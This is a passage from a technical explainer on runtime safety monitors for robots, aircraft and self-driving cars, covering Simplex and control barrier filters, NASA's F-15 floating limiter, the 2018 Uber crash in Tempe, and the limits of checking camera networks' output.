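LAAS-CNRS reports that requirements specific to the robot are very useful in practice, because the standard permissiveness requirement is often why no solution exists. Engineers still have to decide whether to relax a safety property. In the storage area, for example, that decision depended on how badly a falling part could injure someone.

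LAAS-CNRS has also applied SMOF to a third robot, a livestock feeder made by the company Kuhn. The detailed results for the Kuka and Sterela robots concern whether the rules are correct in a model. They don't measure how often the monitors would miss a hazard or stop the robots needlessly in daily use.

### The measured distance

Machin and colleagues assume that the monitor and its equipment are free of faults and that the sensors are "perfect, without uncertainty". They leave engineers to justify this assumption through redundancy and verification.

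In the braking example, the monitor acts on a measurement of d, and the margin covers a measurement error of up to 0.15 metres. Suppose the sensor overstates every distance by 0.5 metres. When the monitor reads 1.60 metres and brakes, the obstacle is only 1.10 metres away. The robot travels 0.3 metres before the brakes take hold, which leaves 0.8 metres for braking, and it hits the obstacle at about 0.8 metres per second. If the sensor doesn't detect the obstacle, the monitor doesn't brake and the robot hits it at full speed.

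NuSMV can't detect either failure, because the model uses the same number for the measured distance and the real one. Engineers can test a laser's accuracy against known distances, but the assumption that the two distances match is much harder to justify when a neural network estimates d from camera images.

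## Simplex: a monitor around an untrusted or learned controller

The robots that SMOF protects can all stand still, but an aircraft in flight or a pole balanced on its end continuously needs good commands. Simplex adds a second controller to supply them.

### Two controllers and a decision rule

Developers at Carnegie Mellon University created Simplex so that engineers could safely change a control system's software while the system was running, according to *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture*, by Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998). A new controller might perform better than the old one but contain a fault that testing had missed. Lui Sha presented the idea more generally in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms that keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

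The design has three parts:

- The high-performance controller does the job well, but nobody has verified it.
- The safety controller is simple enough to verify, though it may be slower or less efficient.
- The decision rule is the safety monitor. It chooses which controller's commands reach the machine.

Sha explained the principle with a sorting program. A fast, complicated program sorts a list, a short check tests whether the list is in order, and a slow but verified program takes over if it is not. A motor command cannot be checked by itself in this way, because full power may be harmless in one situation and fatal in another. The decision rule therefore checks whether the safety controller could still recover from the machine's present state. The set of states from which it could recover is called the recoverable region.

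This region is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, but no controller can prevent the crash.

### A worked example

Let x be a machine's deviation from its target, and let u be the command, which the motor limits to values between −1 and 1. The deviation changes at the rate

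x′ = x + u.

This machine behaves somewhat like a pole tipping over. The further it leans, the faster it falls, and the motor has limited force to push it back.

When x is positive, the safety controller's strongest correction is full force in the other direction, u = −1. x then changes at a rate of x − 1. This rate is −0.1 at x = 0.9, so the deviation shrinks, but +0.1 at x = 1.1, so the deviation keeps growing however long the controller pushes. At exactly 1, the controller can only hold the machine where it is. The same applies on the negative side, so the safety controller can recover the machine only while x lies between −1 and 1.

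A monitor that waited until x reached 1 would switch too late, because it checks the state only at intervals. Suppose it looks every 0.1 seconds. Between two looks the high-performance controller could send any command, and when x is positive the worst is u = 1. Starting from x₀, this gives

x(t) = (x₀ + 1)eᵗ − 1.

The deviation must still be below 1 at the next look:

(x₀ + 1)e^0.1 − 1 < 1, so x₀ < 2e^(−0.1) − 1 ≈ 0.81.

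The monitor must therefore switch once the size of x reaches about 0.81. The worst command takes the machine from 0.80 to 0.99 by the monitor's next check, and the safety controller can then bring it back to zero in about 4.5 seconds. The worst command would take it from 0.85 to 1.04, where the safety controller can no longer bring it back.

The threshold depends on how often the monitor checks the state. It rises to 0.98 with a check every 0.01 seconds and falls to 0.21 with a check every 0.5 seconds. If the interval is 0.69 seconds or more, the high-performance controller can't safely act from any state, because it could drive the machine from 0 to 1 before the next check.

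This threshold assumes the worst possible command. A monitor that checks each command before it reaches the machine can be less strict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an algorithm in which the monitor calculates the state the command would produce one step later, and passes the command on if the safety controller could recover from that state. At x = 0.9, for example, the monitor would accept u = −0.5, which takes x to 0.94 after 0.1 seconds, but reject u = 1, which would take it to 1.10.

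Designers also need a rule for returning control. If the monitor switched back as soon as x fell below 0.81, the two controllers might alternate rapidly, which can wear out the motors. The safety controller can instead keep control until the machine is well inside the recoverable region.

### The safety filter

When Simplex intervenes, it replaces the whole command. A safety filter changes the command as little as it can.

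Engineers describe the boundary of the safe region with a function h, which is positive inside the region and zero on its edge. For the upper boundary in the example, h = 1 − x. The filter passes only commands that satisfy the barrier condition

h′ + αh ≥ 0,

where h′ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number that the engineers choose. The machine may approach the boundary, but it has to slow down as it gets closer. On the boundary itself h is zero, so the condition does not allow h to decrease further, and the machine cannot cross. If some command within the motor's limits always satisfies the condition, h is called a control barrier function.

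In the example, h′ is −(x + u), so the condition becomes

u ≤ α(1 − x) − x.

With α = 5, this is u ≤ 5 − 6x. The table compares the two designs when the high-performance controller keeps requesting the worst command, u = 1:

| Deviation x | Command after the safety filter | Command after Simplex, with a threshold of 0.81 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | −0.4 | −1 |
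| 1.0 | −1 | −1 |

The filter intervenes earlier but more gently. If the controller requested −0.6 at x = 0.9, the filter would pass the command unchanged because it already satisfies the condition. A second condition, with h = 1 + x, protects the lower boundary. For a machine with several motors and boundaries, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step to find the permitted command closest to the one requested.

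The value of α determines how early the filter acts. With α = 1, the condition is u ≤ 1 − 2x, which restricts the controller as soon as x is positive. With a larger α, the filter intervenes later but more abruptly.

If the controller keeps requesting u = 1, the machine approaches x = 1, where full force in the other direction only just holds it and the slightest disturbance pushes it out of the recoverable region. Engineers can avoid this by placing the filter's boundary inside that region, for instance at x = 0.9.

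### Why the controller can be a neural network

Both calculations used only the equation of motion and the motor's limits, and no information about how the high-performance controller chooses its commands. Like Rushby's condition for a safety kernel, the result therefore holds whatever the untrusted software does. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying such a monitor does not become harder as the controller becomes more complex, and that engineers do not have to repeat the verification when they change the controller, for example by retraining a network. Engineers can also use the monitor during training, when a network tries out many bad commands. Researchers call a monitor used this way a "shield".

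The high-performance controller can be a person. Since 2014, some F-16 fighter aircraft have carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up immediately, and performs this manoeuvre when the predicted path comes too close to the ground. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 feet in less than 10 seconds before the system recovered it.

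Pilots accepted this system partly because it rarely interrupts them. Its developers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and one pilot warned that a single false alarm would probably lead pilots to turn it off. To find out when an intervention would feel unnecessary, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they became uncomfortable. The researchers concluded that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained to start a recovery that would avoid hitting the ground.

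The proof holds even if the main controller is poor, but a poor controller makes the machine less useful. A badly trained network might reach the boundary every few seconds, leaving the safety controller in control most of the time. Hobbs and colleagues therefore regard these monitors as a supplement to confidence in the main controller, not a substitute for it.

### NASA's F-15

Classical monitors mostly watched conventional software or human operators. An early exception was NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System, a neural network that flew on a heavily modified F-15. NASA wanted to know whether such a network could help a pilot control a damaged aircraft. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, describes flights in 2006 in which the network learned in real time while the flight control system simulated failures.

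The network was far simpler than a deep neural network. It multiplied a few inputs, such as errors in the aircraft's pitch rate, by weights and added the results, as Bosworth explains in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*. Its output adjusted the conventional controller's commands. But the weights changed during flight whenever the aircraft's response differed too much from the desired one, so engineers could not fully test the network's behaviour before take-off.

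In one series of flights, NASA made the aircraft less stable by changing how its canards, small control surfaces in front of the wings, responded to the airflow. Engineers measured the phase margin, which indicates how much extra lag a control loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. In the most severe failure flown with the network, the phase margin was 17 degrees without the network and 46 degrees with it. But when the pilot repeated one manoeuvre, the network's weights kept changing instead of settling, one reached its limit, and a different stability margin shrank. The network was a good candidate for a monitor because it was useful but hard to predict.

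#### The limits that reacted too late

According to Bosworth's slides on the project, the network ran on a separate, less critical processor, while the main control laws ran on four redundant channels. In *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, Larson, Burken and colleagues identify the worst likely failure as a "hardover", in which the network suddenly commands a large movement of a control surface and holds it.

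NASA's first monitor compared the aircraft's measured motion with fixed limits. If any measurement exceeded its limit, the aircraft returned to its conventional control laws. In a simulated hardover that pitched the nose up, the monitor disengaged the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. The pilots had asked for a change of no more than 2 g. In a roll failure, the sideways acceleration never reached its limit, so the monitor did not act, although the aircraft's response was unacceptable.

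This is the same difficulty as in the worked example. By the time the acceleration reached 6 g, the aircraft had left the region from which the conventional controller could keep it within the required limits. A much lower threshold would have interfered with normal flying, because the test programme included turns at 4 g.

#### The floating limiter

NASA solved the problem by monitoring the network's commands as well. Its "floating limiter" places a window around the current command. The command can change at any speed inside the window, but the window moves slowly.

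Suppose the command is at 0, the window extends from −50 to 50, and the window can move by 1 unit per second. A command that alternates between −40 and 40 passes unchanged, because it never pushes the aircraft in one direction for long. If a fault makes the command jump to 300 and stay there, the limiter passes only about 50 and stops the network from learning. If the command remains at the edge of the window for a set time, which was 0.1 seconds in the pitch axis, the limiter disengages the network.

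In the simulated pitch failure, the floating limiter kept the peak to about 2.3 g instead of 10.5 g. In another simulation, with a canard failure already present, it reduced the peak from 11 g to about 2.5 g. The calculated loads on the forward fuselage stayed below 80% of the design limit, compared with over 200% without the limiter.

The limiter also raised false alarms. For the largest failures, it sometimes disengaged the network during a simulated manoeuvre or almost as soon as the network started. Larson and colleagues traced many of these problems to preprogrammed stick movements, and overcame them by using recordings of real pilots, who compensated for the aircraft's reduced stability. They also gave the limiter different settings for before, during and after a failure, because the network needed looser limits while it was adapting. Even so, pilots had to avoid pulling the stick back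 faster than the window could move.

### A pendulum and a rover

*The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Simplex around neural networks on two laboratory machines. Their 2025 preprint describes the same experiments.

Each machine has one computer, which a program called a hypervisor divides into two isolated parts. The network runs in one part, under Linux. The safety monitor and safety controller run in the other, which also controls the motors. A crash or cyberattack on the network's side should therefore leave the monitor working.

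#### The pendulum

The first machine is a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm to balance a pole at its end. The network has a single hidden layer of 128 neurons, and the team trained it in simulation. It receives the angles and speeds of the arm and the pole and returns a motor command every 4 milliseconds. The safety controller is a standard linear one, which multiplies the same four numbers by fixed constants.

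The monitor combines the four numbers into an "instability index":

index = xᵀPx.

Here x is the list of four numbers, and P is a table of constants that the team calculated from the safety controller's behaviour. States with an index below 1 form an ellipsoid inside the recoverable region. The monitor switches to the safety controller when the index reaches 1 and returns control to the network when it falls below 0.1.

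In the published run, somebody pushed the pendulum hard and the network drove it towards instability. The monitor switched to the safety controller, which steadied the pendulum, and the network then resumed control.

Nesti and colleagues switched to the safety controller at the edge of the ellipsoid without calculating where the next command could take the pendulum, because the computer had little time to spare and the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable region. They acknowledge that guaranteeing stability requires this calculation. They tested the ellipsoid in simulation by sampling states on its boundary while varying the pendulum's properties by 5%, and the safety controller recovered from every state they sampled.

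#### The rover

The second machine is a four-wheeled rover that drives along a 20-metre corridor with two turns. Its lidar uses laser light to measure the distances ahead and at 45 degrees to each side. A neural network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons sets the rover's speed and turning rate from these three distances. The rover uses its camera only to recognise a printed code at the end of the course.

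The recoverable region is hard to calculate for this rover, partly because its wheels slip on the floor. The team instead set three safety zones by experiment. In the outer zone the safety controller limits the speed to 1.5 metres per second, and in the middle zone to 1 metre per second. In the inner zone it stops the rover until a person confirms that it may continue.

The team tested the zones in several ways:

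| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Drive at a wall at close to the maximum speed of about 3 metres per second | The zones slowed the rover and it stopped before the wall |
| Throw a cardboard box in front of the rover | The monitor triggered a stop within one lidar cycle of 0.1 seconds |
| Double the network's output, to imitate a cyberattack | The zones reduced the speed, and the rover finished the course without a safety stop |

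The team recorded no missed or false alarms. However, they report sample runs without saying how many they carried out, so the results show that the design works but not how often it would fail.

The side zones also depend partly on a speed limit inside the network. The team kept the zones small because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor 2 metres wide. They considered this safe because the network's output was limited to 1 metre per second, but the imitation cyberattack raised that limit to 2 metres per second. The rover did not crash, but a monitor that has to contain any command should not rely on a limit inside the network.

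#### What the monitors check

The pendulum's monitor also checks whether the network has delivered a new command on time, because Linux does not guarantee timing. The slowest of 10,000 measured cycles took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available. Neither monitor examines how the network reached its output. Nesti and colleagues mention methods for estimating a network's uncertainty or detecting unfamiliar inputs, but leave them for future work.

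| What a monitor can check | Example | Problem it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The machine's physical state | Pendulum's instability index; rover's distance to obstacles | Danger that develops too fast, or that the sensors do not register |
| The command | F-15's floating limiter; the safety filter | For the floating limiter, a harmful command that builds up slowly |
| The timing of the command | Pendulum's check for a new command | A wrong command that arrives on time |
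| The network itself | Detecting unfamiliar inputs | A wrong command in response to a familiar input |

For a learned controller, the first two kinds of check are the most valuable because they concern the harm itself. The monitor has to intervene when the network sends a dangerous command and does not need to when the command is good, whether or not the network's input was familiar.

### What the guarantee depends on

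#### Finding the recoverable region

In the worked example, a line of algebra gave the recoverable region, but most machines have more variables and more complicated motion. Suppose engineers tried to find the region by dividing each variable into 100 values and testing every combination. The pendulum, with four variables, would need 100 million tests. An aircraft described by twelve variables would need 10²⁴ tests, which would be impossible to run.

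Engineers therefore look for a simpler shape that fits inside the region, such as the pendulum's ellipsoid. Hobbs and colleagues warn that such shapes may be much smaller than the largest safe region. The machine then stays safe, but the monitor interrupts the high-performance controller in states from which the safety controller could easily have recovered.

The alternative is to simulate the safety controller while the machine runs, as the F-16's system does with its pull-up manoeuvre. The monitor then checks only whether the machine can recover from the state it is about to enter, so it doesn't have to map the whole region. In the worked example, a monitor could accept a state if the simulation returned to x = 0 within a fixed time. With a limit of 1 second, it would accept deviations up to 0.63, and with 3 seconds, up to 0.95. A longer simulation gives the high-performance controller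 more freedom, but takes more computing time and is more sensitive to model errors.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* shows that simulation during operation can also replace advance verification of the safety controller. The safety controller proposes a recovery plan, and the monitor checks it before allowing the machine to continue. If a later plan fails the check, the machine can follow the last plan that passed. Even the safety controller could then be a neural network, but the monitor and its model of the machine would still have to be correct.

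#### A machine that changes

A recoverable region is correct only for the machine the engineers modelled. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a machine responds, so that the original Simplex design no longer works. If the motor in the worked example lost half its force, the safety controller could recover the machine only from deviations below 0.5. A monitor that still switched at 0.81 would switch too late. Wang and colleagues developed RSimplex to handle physical and software failures that occur together.

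This problem was acute on the F-15, because the network was most useful when the aircraft was damaged, which was also when the conventional controller that replaced it was weakest. In the most severe failure that NASA flew without the network, the aircraft was barely stable. NASA therefore increased the severity of the failures step by step, and flew each one with the conventional controller alone before engaging the network. This is possible in a planned experiment, but engineers cannot rehearse every kind of damage an aircraft might suffer in service.

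#### Knowing the state

Like SMOF, all these designs assume that the monitor has accurate information about the machine's state. If engineers know that the sensor's error in the worked example never exceeds 0.1, they can allow for it by switching at a reading of 0.71 instead of 0.81. Such a bound is realistic for the pendulum, whose sensors measure the angles of the arm and pole directly. The rover's monitor uses lidar rather than camera images because distances from a camera are less accurate and usually require learned software. But the network uses the same lidar distances, so if the laser passes through a glass door, the network may steer the rover towards the door and the monitor will not stop it.

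A safety filter needs the same information, because it calculates h from the measured state. For example, on an aircraft that taxis by camera, either design needs another way to determine the aircraft's position.

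## The 2018 Uber crash: learned perception with the car's own emergency braking disabled

The monitors around learned controllers relied on sensors that measured the machine's state fairly directly. In city traffic, a self-driving car's software has to interpret its sensor data to work out which measurements belong to a person and where that person is going. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian.

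The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a 2017 Volvo XC90. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added a lidar, eight radars, eleven cameras and its own driving software, which was still under development. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

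### From detection to predicted path

Uber's software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its class and its tracking history (its earlier positions). The software usually assigned the object a goal based on its class. For example, the goal of a vehicle in a traffic lane was to continue along that lane.

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the software stopped using an object's history whenever the object's class changed. Suppose that three readings place an object 6, 5 and 4 metres to the left of the car's lane. From these, a program can calculate that the object will reach the lane after four more readings. If the class changes at the third reading, the program can use only the 4-metre position, which isn't enough to calculate the object's speed or direction.

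The software assigned no goal to objects in the class "other", so it treated them as stationary. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, because Uber had not designed it to account for jaywalking. It could still predict that these pedestrians would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians and could use their observed movement.

The NTSB's timeline shows the effect on the predicted path:

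| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar detects the pedestrian, about 350 feet (107 m) ahead |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | Lidar detects her as a new object |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | The new class has no history |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car | The class has stayed the same, so the software uses history and goal |
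| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and the left lane | Each change removes the history |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Another new class |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | The class has stayed the same |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | The software plans to steer around her on the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | The plan no longer works; the software registers an emergency and holds back braking |
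| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | An alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | – | The operator starts to steer |

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, none of the paths predicted for the pedestrian crossed the car's path. The plan to steer around her also depended on a wrong prediction. She was walking from left to right, so passing on her right would have put the car in her path.

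### One second without braking

Uber had limited its software's braking to a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, which could change by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. If avoiding a collision required exceeding these limits, the software held back braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". During this second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. Uber had introduced the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres.

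If the danger remained after the delay, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began slowing the car gently, without braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

In Tempe, the car was travelling at 43 mph (69 km/h) when the delay began and hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, having slowed slightly for a planned turn. Even without the delay, the braking limits would have left little time to slow down. At the permitted rate, deceleration takes 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to build from zero to its maximum, and only 1.2 seconds remained. By a rough calculation, immediate braking within these limits would still have led to an impact at 30 to 35 mph.

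The car itself could brake harder. Police tests indicated an average deceleration of about 9 metres per second squared on that road, enough to stop the car from 43 mph in about 21 metres. The pedestrian was about 22 metres away when the software registered the emergency. Full braking at that moment might just have stopped the car in time, although this estimate leaves out the time the brakes need to take effect.

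The NTSB accepted that a short delay may be technically reasonable in a system still under development, where false alarms are likely. But it criticised combining the delay with the rule against braking to soften an impact, because together they left the operator as the main protection in an emergency.

### The operator as the safety monitor

The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. Its first alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to be useful, so the operator had to notice the danger unaided.

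An attentive driver could probably have prevented the crash. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, about 74 metres from the crash site, and the street lighting was bright enough to see the pedestrian. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to detect her and start braking in time.

The operator was looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked there for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and her last glance began 6 seconds before impact and lasted about 5 seconds. She had already completed this route 73 times with the software driving. Research the NTSB cites shows that people are poor at monitoring automation and worse at detecting failures when failures are rare.

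Uber had also reduced the chance that anyone would notice such a lapse. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried a second employee, who recorded unusual events and could also watch the road. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Cameras in the cars filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings.

### The Volvo's own emergency braking

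The Volvo came from the factory with City Safety, a system that used radar and a camera to warn the driver of a collision and brake automatically if the driver did not react. It could detect pedestrians and bicyclists. The system was active when a person drove one of Uber's test cars, but the car automatically deactivated it when Uber's software was driving.

Uber and Volvo gave two technical reasons for disabling the car's own emergency braking. Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so either system could misinterpret the other's signals. The brake module also had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands from the two systems. Uber delayed its own system's braking for a different reason, the fear of false alarms. In its coverage of the preliminary findings, Automotive Fleet had reported that Volvo's braking was disabled to "reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior".

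After the crash, Volvo simulated how its system would have responded. It ran 20 variations of the pedestrian's walking speed and crossing angle, and assumed the driver did nothing. The system would have issued a warning 2.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it. In 17 of the 20 runs the car avoided her, because it slowed enough for her to walk clear of its path. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

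The simulations assumed ideal sensors and had the system recognise the pedestrian at 50 metres, so they show what the braking could have achieved with prompt recognition. The real system might have taken longer to recognise a person in a dark coat at night. In recordings from two of the test car's forward cameras, the pedestrian became visible only about 2 seconds before impact. The car was also travelling near the maximum speed at which City Safety could respond to pedestrians, 43 mph.

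Physical tests give some further support to the idea that the factory braking system could have helped. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, sent an XC90 of the same model year, travelling at the speed of the Tempe car, towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. In European safety tests, a Volvo S90 with the same generation of equipment avoided a crossing adult dummy when travelling at up to 37 mph. The NTSB concluded that the factory system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

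### When a monitor and the main system interfere

The Volvo test car had a tested safety monitor, but it was inactive when the car crashed. Ranger's designers made each joint follow the safer of two conflicting commands, and Simplex has an explicit rule for choosing between controllers. The Volvo's brakes had no such rule because Volvo had built its system to assist a human driver and had not planned for a second computer that could brake.

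Uber and Volvo solved both problems after the crash. Uber moved its radars to a different frequency, and the companies defined which system has priority when both request emergency braking. When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, Volvo's system stayed active while Uber's software drove. The interference was an engineering problem that took months to fix, and Uber had tested on public roads before the crash without fixing it.

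The priority rule depends on the circumstances because always following the stronger braking command, though simpler, could make the car brake needlessly, which can cause crashes. In April 2024, test cars from the robotaxi company Zoox twice braked unnecessarily hard, and a motorcycle hit the car from behind each time, according to a recall chronology published by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. One car was reacting to a bicyclist beside it, and the other wrongly predicted a collision. Zoox considered the risk low and changed the software. The chronology attributes the braking to the driving software in general, so it does not show that a separate monitor was at fault.

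Uber also removed the one-second delay, allowed the car to brake to soften an impact, and quadrupled the limit on how quickly deceleration could build up. It reported no increase in false alarms, but it was now testing at no more than 25 mph. A car needs less than a third of the distance to stop from 25 mph that it needs from 45 mph, so the result does not establish how often the new software would brake needlessly at the speed of the Tempe crash.

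### No independent check of perception

The other lesson concerns how the software interpreted sensor data. Uber's system reported no sensor failures during the trip, and radar and lidar detected the pedestrian in time. The software made its error when classifying her and predicting her path. The emergency braking used the same predictions, which placed her outside the car's path, so it registered no danger for more than four seconds after the first detection.

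A second perception system could have compared its own result with Uber's. City Safety, which had its own radar and camera, would have done this to a limited extent, but it was designed to intervene only shortly before a collision. A check that acted earlier could have tracked the object's position without classifying it, and slowed the car when the object approached the car's lane. Another could have treated repeated changes in the object's classification as a sign that the software's estimate was unreliable. Either check might also have slowed the car for many harmless objects, so engineers would have had to measure how often it interrupted normal driving.

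The crash is only partly an example of a failure in learned perception. The NTSB notes that automated driving relies on machine learning, but it describes only the classifier's outputs, not its inner workings. The rule that discarded an object's history and the lack of a goal for jaywalkers were design choices, and Uber changed both after the crash. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software correctly classified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber ran this test after learning how the old software had failed, so it shows little about how the new software would handle a different error.

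### The safety board's findings on the cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system. Contributing factors were Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective supervision of operators, and its failure to address their growing inattention. The NTSB attributed all three factors to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's testing division had no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan.

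The board also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. A working monitor might have saved her life despite all these failures, but its absence was partly a result of them. A company with better risk management would have had to replace the protection it switched off or postpone its tests. One crash is not enough evidence to estimate how often perception fails or how many failures an independent check would catch.

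### Backup systems in driverless cars in 2026

Driverless taxis have no operator behind the wheel, so their backup systems have to act on their own. Zoox's main driving software plans a trajectory, the path and speed the car will follow. According to Zoox (2026), an additional collision-checking layer examines this trajectory with "its own perception and algorithms" and can intervene if the trajectory is unsafe. This addresses the gap in Uber's design, because a classification error in the main system need not affect the check.

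The separation may not extend to the sensors. A Zoox job advertisement, *Senior Software Engineer*, describes a Collision Avoidance System that runs parallel to the main software. This system, apparently the same layer, processes raw data from the car's sensors with a mixture of geometric algorithms and deep learning. Engineers can inspect the geometric algorithms more easily. But if both systems use the same lidar, both lose the same measurements when dirt covers it.

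Waymo, which has driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, uses several kinds of backup. Its website describes independent collision-avoidance systems that watch for people and vehicles ahead of and behind the car, and slow or stop it if the main system does not respond. A second computer can bring the car to a safe stop if the main one fails, and the steering and brakes have backups too. These backups protect against broken equipment. If the main system overlooks a pedestrian, the collision-avoidance systems can protect that person, provided that they do not make the same mistake.

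Waymo also checks each planned trajectory before the car follows it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an "independent onboard validation layer" that compares trajectories with physical limits and traffic laws. The layer itself uses AI. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, is cautious about relying on a single AI system because even the best models still "hallucinate" and a car cannot undo the consequences.

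The validation layer appears to be only partly independent. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the company's foundation model, a large network trained for many driving tasks, produces both the trajectories and signals for validating them. The onboard software has the same structure. If the validation layer takes its list of nearby objects from that software, it would not check the trajectory against a pedestrian missing from the list.

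Zoox estimates how safe its cars are from simulations, road data and tests, including closed-course tests of situations that are difficult for perception. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) points out that this is the company's own method, not an independent certification. In the documents described here, neither company reports how often its backup systems intervened, how many interventions were unnecessary, or how many hazards the systems missed.

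Outside researchers have measured the safety of Waymo's cars as a whole. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the US road safety institute IIHS, found that the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, counting crashes that people would typically report to the police. The main driving software, the sensors and the backup systems could all contribute to this difference, and comparing whole cars with human drivers cannot separate their effects.

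## Why the old rules cannot check a camera network's output

Zoox and Waymo both use AI in the systems that check their cars' main software. A braking rule like the factory robot's would be much easier to verify, but it cannot catch every mistake that a camera network makes. In a car whose emergency braking depends on such a network, the network reports the position of every pedestrian it finds in each image, and the car brakes if one of them is in its path and too close. The worst mistake is to overlook a pedestrian, because the car then does not brake.

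Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, and the later survey by Ferreira and colleagues explain why classical monitors have trouble with this case. Together, their reasons form an argument with six premises:

1. A classical rule needs a trusted state estimate.
2. In this car, the network supplies the state estimate.
3. No exact specification defines which pixels make a pedestrian, so no rule can test the network's answer against one.
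4. Often, no independent source outside machine learning can confirm the answer.
5. A checker able to judge the image would be about as complex as the network, so it would not have the simplicity that makes a monitor trustworthy.
6. The network's confidence score can be high when its answer is wrong.

Neither work states the premise about complexity in this form, but both expect a monitor to be simple, and the premise follows from that. If all six premises held without exception, no simple monitor could detect that the network had missed a pedestrian. Some of them hold only in part, so useful checks are still possible.

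### From laser distances to camera images

The factory robot's laser measures the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is exactly what its rule needs. For emergency braking in traffic, Ferreira and colleagues consider two rules for raw sensor data, one based on laser distances and the other on camera pixels. The car should stop for a pedestrian but may only need to slow down a little for a moving vehicle. A rule based on laser distances cannot distinguish the two, so it would have to stop the car for both. A rule based on camera pixels is not feasible, because colour values alone do not indicate whether a collision is likely.

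The objection to laser distances can be partly answered by adding radar, which also measures how fast the distance is changing. Suppose the car is following another at 50 km/h, 15 metres behind. If it reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 16.6 metres to stop. The factory robot's rule assumes a stationary obstacle, so under that rule the car would brake at once. A monitor that uses both measurements can let the car continue while the gap stays constant, without knowing that the object ahead is a vehicle.

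The network is still necessary for finding people. A warehouse operator could require workers to wear radio tags that a simple receiver can detect without a camera, but a city cannot require tags for everyone who crosses a street.

### The missing specification

Engineers can define exactly when two green traffic lights conflict, but they have no such definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels. A rule that required an upright shape with two legs, between 1.5 and 2 metres tall, would miss small children, wheelchair users and people in long coats, and would accept a figure on a poster. Engineers train networks on labelled images because they cannot write a rule that covers all these cases.

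Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, give a formula for a network's error rate that shows what is missing:

G = Σₓ [N(x) ≠ f(x)] × O(x).

Here x is an image, N(x) is the network's answer, f(x) is the right answer, and O(x) is the probability that the system will receive x in use. The square bracket equals 1 if the network is wrong and 0 if it is right. G is therefore the probability that the network gives a wrong answer on a random image received in use.

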